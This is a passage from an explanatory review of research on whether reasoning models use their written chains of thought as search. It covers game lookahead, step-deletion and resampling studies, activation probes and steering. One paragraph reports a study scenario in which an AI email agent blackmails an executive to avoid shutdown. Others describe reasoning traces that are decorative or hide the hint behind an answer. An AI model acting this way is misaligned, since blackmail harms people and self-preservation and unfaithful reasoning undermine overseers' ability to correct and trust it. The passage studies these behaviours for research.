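To see which parts of the tree affected the choice, Chen and colleagues fitted four rules to each model's moves. All four use a heuristic $h(s)$, which scores a position $s$ by counting pairs, threes and fours for the player, subtracting the opponent's, and giving credit for pieces near the center. The weights are fitted separately for each model. Another factor adjusts how much threats count depending on whose turn it is.

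The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes the values up by minimax, which assumes that each player will choose what is best for themselves:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the tree ends at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ stands for the positions that follow $s$ in the tree. The *myopic* rule applies $h$ to the position right after the model's own move and ignores everything below it. The *discounted* rule gives weight $1-\gamma$ to $h$ at the position itself and $\gamma$ to the value passed up from below. The *no-tree* rule applies $h$ to every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it. Under each rule, a move's probability is proportional to $e^{V}$.

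Suppose a trace covers two moves, A and B. Move A builds a row of three and leads to a position worth 5. The trace includes two possible replies to A. One leaves a position worth 4, but the other creates two threats at once and leaves a position worth −4. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the two replies to it in the trace leave positions worth 3 and 2. The only other legal move, C, is worth 6 but does not appear in the trace.

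| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Chance of playing A | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 5 | 3 | 6 | 26% | C |
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | not considered | 88% | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | not considered | 77% | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | not considered | 12% | B |
| Full tree | −4 | 2 | not considered | 0.2% | B |

A player who acted on this tree would choose B, because the opponent can answer A with the double threat. If a player keeps choosing A in such positions, it is writing down the opponent's replies without using them to choose its move.

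The language models behaved like the second player. For each of the 13 with enough data, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. Where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier work on the same game, by contrast, tree search predicted human players' moves better.

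All the rules that used the tree beat the no-tree rule. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the researchers dropped any turn on which the chosen move was missing from the tree. But the advantage was largest for models whose traces mentioned only a few moves. This suggests that much of the choice in these models happens in the selection of which moves to mention, but the trace does not record how that selection is made.

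Chen and colleagues checked the result by simulating players that followed the full-tree or the myopic rule exactly. The fitting procedure identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models. They also replaced the heuristic with a more general one. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, but γ rose to 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. These values are not negligible. In the example above, any γ over 0.25 switches the choice from A to B.

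The full-tree rule may also be too easy to beat. It scores a move mentioned only in passing by the board right after that move, but scores a move with an imagined reply by the board after the opponent has added a piece. This tends to lower the value of the moves the model examined most closely, which are often its favorites. The factor for whose turn it is can correct some of this, but perhaps not all. A model that used its lookahead in some other way could therefore look myopic, and the simulations would not reveal this because they included only the two rules.

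### Cutting branches out of the trace

The researchers then edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and by how far ahead it looked. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, closed the reasoning section and had the model give its move at once. This table shows how often the move changed, with one figure for each model:

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
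|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs that name only the model's own first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns, so the models were not just copying their last sentence. Removing the analysis of the chosen move had a far larger effect than removing another branch, so that analysis mattered. But in many turns the model still played the same move with no analysis of it left in the trace, so the board or the remaining text was enough to produce it.

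Chen and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that deep lookahead has a negligible effect on the choice. But the paragraphs they put back can include the verdict on a branch, such as a sentence saying that a move looks strong, as long as it names no replies. Similarly, a chess player who has analyzed a position and written "the knight move wins" can throw the analysis away and still play the right move. The deletions show that the model does not need the lookahead once it has the verdict, but the lookahead may still have helped produce that verdict.

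The same problem would arise in Countdown. If someone deleted every failed attempt from the line, a model would still read off 18 − 2 = 16. A failed attempt helps determine what the model tries next, but the answer doesn't depend on it afterwards.

The fitted rules avoid this objection because they test whether the imagined positions predict the move, regardless of where the verdict appears. The two methods have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so these models probably make little use of their deeper lookahead.

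Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might ignore the deep lookahead they write. A transformer may be bad at comparing values scattered across a long text. Models may also follow some rule other than minimax, such as reacting to the most obvious threat, and the models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. Ignoring deep lookahead may also be sensible. If a model places each imagined piece correctly 85% of the time, a position four moves ahead is right only about half the time, and acting on it could do more harm than good. Training that doesn't penalize length would leave the unused lookahead in the text.

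A player who looks only one move ahead is still searching, since they generate candidate moves, compare them and play the best. These models seem to search in this sense at the top level of the tree, while much of their text about deeper levels seems only to resemble search. How far this extends beyond one game is unclear. Looking ahead in a game usually gives only an estimate, while a line of algebra can end in a definite contradiction, which is harder to ignore. The strongest models are also missing from the study's tournament because their traces are hidden.

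### Steps with and without an effect

In mathematics there is no standard heuristic for scoring a half-finished solution, so researchers edit the trace instead. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step separately. They cut the trace after a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. They repeated this after making small random changes to the numbers in the step. Then they repeated both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed.

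Let $S_x(c)$ be the recorded probability, where $x$ is 1 if the step is intact and 0 if it is altered, and $c$ does the same for the earlier text. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|S_1(1) - S_0(1)| + |S_1(0) - S_0(0)|\,\Big)$$

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier work is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when it is not. The score is (0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26, so a redundant check still counts if the model would rely on it when needed. Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect *decorative*, with a cutoff of 0.005.

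On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B fell at or below this cutoff, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had most of the effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one case, the altered earlier text was wrong and the model's check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

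These shares probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The score depends on what the model would answer immediately after the step, so it can miss a step that matters only later. Ruling out 22 − 11 in Countdown would hardly affect an immediate guess, but it changes what the model tries next. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which this bias would produce.

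They also found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. As in four-in-a-row, this shows that the model can get the answer from the remaining text, but not that it could have written that text without the deleted steps. A training experiment gives better evidence. After Nemotron3-Nano-30B was trained on 300 of these shortened traces, the average length of its own traces on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the reduction is one third.) At least a third of this model's text was therefore unnecessary even for producing the solution, though its traces were short to begin with.

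### When the answer does not need the chain

A stricter question is whether the model needs any of its chain of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this before and after reinforcement learning. They cut the chain after each token $k$, make the model answer, and compare the probability of its final answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after the full chain, $p_T$:

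$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model already favors its final answer before writing anything, and nothing it writes changes that, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is zero. CIR also covers the case where the model has written almost none of the chain, so unlike the score for single steps, it doesn't overlook steps that matter only later.

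Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On a task that involved applying a series of operations to a matrix, the written reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions as accuracy rose.

They then trained the same model to answer directly, without a chain. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant to the model and uninformative to a reader, the reasoning version scored about 5 points lower than the direct version on average. On the remaining tasks it scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can leave a model writing reasoning it does not need, as one would expect when the reward checks only the answer.

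This result is weaker evidence about search, because many of these tasks may be simple enough for the network to do in a few passes without needing the text. On Countdown, where the model has to try combinations, causal importance rose during training. The starting point also mattered, as it had for backtracking in the earlier Countdown experiments. On eight tasks where causal importance had been near zero, imitating 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised it to about 0.4 and improved accuracy.

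Difficulty has a similar effect in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer at successive points in their traces. Another model read the same text and judged whether it had reached an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, which has mostly factual questions, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the start, well before the second model could tell that the text had reached an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started out far less accurate and improved as the text progressed.

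Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two kinds of prediction improved. For R1, the gap between the rates was 0.505 on the factual questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions some of that model's text came after it had settled on an answer. A model's traces can therefore be mostly for show on easy questions without being so on hard ones. MATH is fairly easy for current models, which may explain some of the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found there.

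### Resampling from a sentence

Forcing an immediate answer hides what a sentence leads the model to write next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model continue. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model write 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. Of the second group, they used only those where the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The importance of a sentence $S$ is the divergence between the resulting distributions of final answers:

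$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

Suppose a problem has two likely answers. If 80% of continuations reach the right answer with a given sentence and 30% reach it without that sentence, the sentence's importance is 0.58. If 75% reach it without the sentence, the importance is 0.007.

The researchers tested 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using both resampling and forced answers. Calculations appeared to matter most with forced answers, while the most important sentences with resampling were plans and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking. A plan rarely changes the model's immediate answer, but it determines which calculations follow. Once the plan is in place, the model will usually do the calculation even if the sentence containing it is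 resampled.

In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counts four binary digits for each of the five digits and gets 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that end correctly falls. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. It calculates 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicts with 20, it rechecks both conversions and traces the error to the leading zero. Forced answers don't show the importance of sentence 13 at all, because the model still can't answer correctly at that point.

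This is close to what the search view predicts. The model proposed an answer, tried another method, got a conflicting result and used the conflict to decide what to check. In the seating problem, R1 also flagged a conflict between 720 and 240, but never found the cause.

However, the choice of traces favored this result. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the outcome was open when it began to write. They also ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Much of a typical trace may come after that point. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three models with about 32 billion parameters proposed an answer eight times per trace on average, and that in about 87% of traces all the proposed answers were the same.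 So the findings that many steps are decorative and that a few sentences are decisive can both be right, even about the same trace.

### What edits can miss

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that when they removed a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the same idea tended to reappear later. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared and counted the attempts. Their main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI model that handles a company's email can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Completely removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect, which a single deletion would have understated.

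The source of the new text also matters. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar content that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. A model seems to ignore or overwrite text that it would not have written. The numbers altered by Zhao and colleagues are such text, so some steps in their study may look decorative because the model ignored the alteration. This comparison used decisions, though, and the effect could be smaller in mathematics.

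An unchanged answer can mean that the model is checking its work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their traces and inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or unrelated text. On problems that all nine could normally solve, the models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Recovery sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace. When another model paraphrased the trace without changing its content, these expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. The paraphrasing may have done harm in other ways, but the result suggests that such phrases help the model catch errors. A model has no chance to catch errors this way in an experiment that demands an immediate answer.

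The models are less reliable at recognizing a correct solution. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted full correct solutions into traces on AIME 2024 problems. The models often expressed doubt about the solution, kept writing, and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. This could mean that they evaluate solutions poorly, or that they are less likely to accept text in an unfamiliar style. The experiment was small and can't distinguish between these explanations.

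Another experiment by Macar and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that the text itself influences the answer. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a misleading hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by increasingly long portions of that trace. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Since the hint was gone, only the trace could have passed on its effect. The trace therefore helped decide the answer, even though it was a poor account of why the model had first preferred that answer.

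None of this shows that reinforcement learning taught models to use their text in this way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped traces between an earlier and a later checkpoint of one model. It found no reliable evidence that further training had changed how much the model was affected by which checkpoint wrote the trace. But both checkpoints solved at least 98% of the problems without any trace, so the test left little room for a difference to appear.

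Resampling could also help settle whether deep lookahead guides the model's choice of move in four-in-a-row. An experimenter could stop a trace just before the model writes an opponent's reply, sample continuations with different replies, and let each run to a decision. If the model dropped a candidate move whenever it wrote a winning reply to it, the lookahead would be guiding its choice, even though the model could later do without the text.

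## What happens inside the network

Editing a trace can show that a model uses what it has written, but not how it evaluates an idea or what leads it to drop one. Those steps take place in the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 activations per token in each layer. Anyone with the model's weights can read and change these numbers while the model runs.

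### Reading activations and changing them

A *linear probe* tests whether activations contain some piece of information. Researchers record the activations $a$ at many points in many traces and label each point, for example by whether the model's latest answer is right. They look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot a + b$ positive where the label is yes and negative where it is no. If the formula also predicts the labels on new traces, the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. The probe may also have picked up the label from something simpler. Careful researchers therefore train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and check that it does much worse.

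A *steering vector* tests influence. Researchers average the activations at points where a behaviour occurs and subtract the average over all points:

$$v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

If a network had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) just before backtracking and (1, 2) overall, $v$ would be the difference, (2, −1). The researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations as the model writes. If the model then backtracks more, its later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't prove that backtracking normally happens this way, since adding a large multiple of $v$ can have effects that ordinary activations never have.

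*Activation patching* is more precise. Researchers run the network on two almost identical inputs and copy one activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes, it depended on information in that activation.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

These methods have worked best on networks that play games, because researchers know what a search in a game should contain. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. They removed the tree search and kept the network that proposes moves, which runs once per position and still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They examined this network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

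In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before any piece has moved. Patching the activations for the square where the third move lands would, on average, lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%, whereas patching the most sensitive unrelated square would lower it to about 37%. One component also passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

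Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, a process they say could be called search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

But the network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead was working in these puzzles too. In 97.0% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the last layers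 shifted toward safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this shift, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So even if researchers located a search inside a reasoning model, they would still have to show how often it decides the answer.

### A search algorithm in a Sokoban network

The case for search is stronger in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent trained only by rewards, with no built-in model of how the game works. Its network passes activations through the same layers three times before each move. The researchers would call its behaviour planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on them.

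A probe predicted, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, its plans became more accurate during the 15 extra passes through the network.

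They also built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that the plan favored the long route. Changes to the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar agent. The network keeps several grids of activations, each tied to a direction. A high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. Some weights extend a route by copying the value to the next square. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases its last steps, so another route can replace it. When two routes conflict, the one with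 the stronger activations suppresses the other.

Training on rewards alone produced this mechanism, which generates candidates, evaluates them and backtracks. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues define as requiring both a search and an explicit objective. The evidence for the search is good, but the evidence for a separate objective is weaker because the same activations serve as both the plan and its score.

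A reasoning model writes its candidates down, so it doesn't need to hold a whole plan in its activations. But the activations would still have to supply what the text leaves out, including a signal that evaluates the current line of work and a link from that signal to the decision to continue, stop or go back. To test for this, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the decision changes, as in Sokoban, and check whether the base model already had the signal. This is harder than in a game because no fixed location in the network corresponds to a half-finished proof.

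### Directions that make a model backtrack

Researchers have found directions in reasoning models' activations that control how often the models backtrack. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and two other behaviours in three models distilled from R1. GPT-4o labelled the sentences that showed each behaviour. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The researchers did not measure whether the backtracking came at better moments or led to more right answers, so a direction that controlled only a style of writing could give the same result.

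Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, then asked where such a direction comes from. They took traces written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 and ran them through its base model. They computed a steering vector from the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Adding this vector to the distilled model raised the share of words such as "wait" about as much as adding a vector computed from the distilled model itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions score close to zero. The base model's vector did not work by directly making the word "wait" more likely.

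This supports the elicitation view, because the base model's activations already distinguished the moments before a backtrack. But neither vector made the base model backtrack, no matter how strongly the researchers applied it. Training seems to have taught the model to respond to a representation it already had, rather than just increasing how often it did something it could already do.

It is unclear what the direction represents. The base model was processing finished traces, so the direction may reflect hesitant wording rather than a flaw in the reasoning. Ward and colleagues found it active in many places where no backtrack followed, which makes it a poor probe for backtracking. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the effect was smaller than the vector's. Ward and colleagues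 tested only one pair of models, and the distilled one was trained by imitation rather than with outcome rewards.

### Learning when to use an ability

The type of training matters a great deal. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds, then fitted a vector for each kind that would make the base model write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply.

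The table shows results for several pairs on MATH-500. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and trained models that steering closed.

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base | Base with steering | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
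| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitating R1's traces | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The published average for distilled models is 11%, but that seems to include a model trained by both methods, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while imitation teaches new ones. This agrees with the pass@k results, in which distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve and RLVR mostly did not. The last row covers the same pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, and its result is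 consistent with their failure to make the base model backtrack.

The timing and choice of vectors matter. For two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, applying a randomly chosen vector at the same points closed only 20–28% of the gap. Applying vectors at random points closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model.

Steering did worse on harder problems than its 76% average. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, it closed only 49–60% of the gap on the two sets of competition problems. The remaining gap could reflect new abilities, or just steering vectors that work imperfectly.

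The word "when" may also leave out part of what the trained model contributed. The steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, too few to pass the base model an answer. But the trained model processed the work so far and determined when to steer. If it triggered a check because it had detected a likely mistake, it was supplying the evaluation that a search needs. The same doubt applies to the experiment in which a base model used one token in 25 from its trained version.

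### Whether the model registers that it is right

A search needs a signal that it has succeeded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for one in QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", used another model to label each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict those labels from the activations at the end of each segment.

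The researchers scored the probes mainly by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained and tested on the same type of problem scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so the signal may be partly specific to a type of problem.

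Zhang and colleagues also report that probes could predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. The probes' accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch to 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers in that dataset were right, so labeling every answer right would score almost as well as the probes did at the end. The AUC of 0.84 is better evidence that the model's activations contain information about correctness, but it was measured after the model had written the answer.

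The signal was weaker in an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size, which suggests that training on long traces strengthened it. But the two models answered in different styles, so the comparison isn't exact. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that fluctuations in activations separate correct from incorrect traces, and that its measure of these fluctuations is higher in reasoning models.

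The distilled models don't make full use of the signal. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model as soon as the probe gave its current answer at least a 90% chance of being right. The model wrote 19% fewer tokens with the same accuracy, 88.6%. Lowering the threshold to 85% cut tokens by 24% and accuracy by 0.4 points. Much of the checking after a first answer therefore continues when the activations already indicate that the answer is probably right. This would explain why so much of the checking changes nothing. The model might use the signal for other decisions, such as when to abandon a wrong answer, but the experiment tested only stopping.

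In a simpler case, a model does act on its own evaluation. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's recipe. The model learned to write one attempt per line and end each with a verdict. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, it tries 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and writes "not 28", then tries 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "this works".

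Just before the verdict, a probe could usually predict with over 90% accuracy whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could reverse the verdict, making the model accept a wrong result or reject a right one. Lee and colleagues then traced the check to attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number in the question when the model reached that number. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognizing a solution.

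This is an evaluation step that controls what the model writes next. By contrast, many of the rejections in Patel's cryptarithm experiments did not follow from the arithmetic. But comparing a result with a number in the question is about the easiest check possible, and a model writing a proof has nothing so simple to compare with. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in the base model and in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. So reinforcement learning probably did not create the check from scratch, although it may have taught the model to run it after every attempt.

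### Search without written reasoning

If activations can hold an evaluation, they might also hold other parts of the search. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that they often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. It notes that steering a few internal features can improve accuracy even without a prompt asking for a written chain. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) says models are unlikely to work out their whole path before they start writing.

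In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing out its steps. Before it answers, Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and see what it would answer. Cui and Ye ran it for 30 passes on 260 four-option questions and averaged the results over 25 orderings of the options.

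When asked what starfish are, the model first spreads its probability across the options, then favors "fish", then switches to the right answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a switch as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three passes and another later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of instances, and accuracy in those instances was 34% higher than in the rest. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

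The 34% difference in accuracy is probably relative. The model reached the right answer 52% of the time when it backtracked, which implies about 39% accuracy without backtracking. If the difference were 34 percentage points, accuracy without backtracking would be 18%, worse than guessing. The comparison also doesn't show that backtracking helps, because the two groups contain different questions. Better evidence is that the abandoned answers all appear to have been wrong, so stopping the model before it backtracked would have given a wrong answer every time.

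Cui and Ye also replaced the wrong options with implausible ones. In their detailed results, the model explored for 54% more passes with plausible options than with implausible ones, so the implausible options shortened exploration by about 35%. Their abstract gives the reduction as 54%. When none of the options was right, the model never settled firmly on any of them. In both cases, the amount of processing depends on the options, as it would in a search.

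Multiple-choice questions, though, leave out much of what makes search difficult. The question supplies all the candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate any, and it has no partial solutions to return to. "Backtracking" here means that the leading answer changed, which could happen in any repeated calculation that starts with loose associations and gradually corrects them. Leela's preferred move also changes across layers, from simple captures to better moves. To show search in the stricter sense, the model would have to build an answer in several steps, and its activations would have to record a failed step and influence which step it tries next. Cui and Ye did not test open-ended problems or larger models.

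## How accuracy grows with longer thinking

If a reasoning model searches as it writes, it should solve more problems when it can write more. OpenAI made this relationship famous with o1. A chart in its 2024 announcement shows o1's accuracy on AIME problems, with one answer per problem, rising steadily with test-time compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, and the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes the trend as a constant gain in accuracy each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

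### Two ways to draw the curve

The obvious interpretation of OpenAI's accuracy plot for o1 is that OpenAI made the model think for longer and measured the effect. Lambert suggests on Interconnects that OpenAI could instead have sampled many answers to each problem, sorted them into bins by the number of tokens they used, and plotted the accuracy of each bin. This method would require neither search nor control over how long o1 thinks.

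Lambert's recipe gives a rising curve only if longer answers are more often right. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *s1*. They sampled a 32-billion-parameter model repeatedly until its answers fit under a length limit, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. They suggest that answers get longer when the model makes mistakes and has to backtrack.

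Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured the effect of longer thinking in two ways, using the same logic-grid puzzles. When they ranked five answers to each question by length, the longer answers from Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini were less often right. When they asked the same models for more reasoning, accuracy rose. Sorting answers by length can therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of longer thinking.

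None of this was tested on o1, so Lambert's account could still be true of OpenAI's chart. But OpenAI's announcement also mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", which suggests that the company could control how much compute o1 used. The announcement does not describe what the setting changed.

### What different processes predict

Even in a controlled experiment, the curve of accuracy against thinking length may not show whether a model searches. Suppose a problem has ten candidate answers, and the model can recognize the right one when it tries it. A model that never repeats a failed answer succeeds within five tries 50% of the time. A model that picks at random each time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Within ten tries, the first model succeeds 100% of the time and the second 65%. With 1,000 candidates, though, both models succeed within five tries only about 0.5% of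 the time.

Evaluating partial work helps much more. Suppose a solution consists of two choices with ten options each, which makes 100 combinations. A model that can tell when its first choice is right can settle that choice before it starts on the second:

| Tries | Independent guesses | With memory | With memory and a check on the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | 10% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 11% | 55% |
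| 20 | 18.2% | 20% | 100% |

On a single problem, these processes give curves with different shapes. A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, which hides the difference. Suppose it has five equal groups of problems, with 2, 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 candidates per problem. The average scores are:

| Tries per problem | With memory | Independent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 31% | 29% |
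| 100 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 88% |

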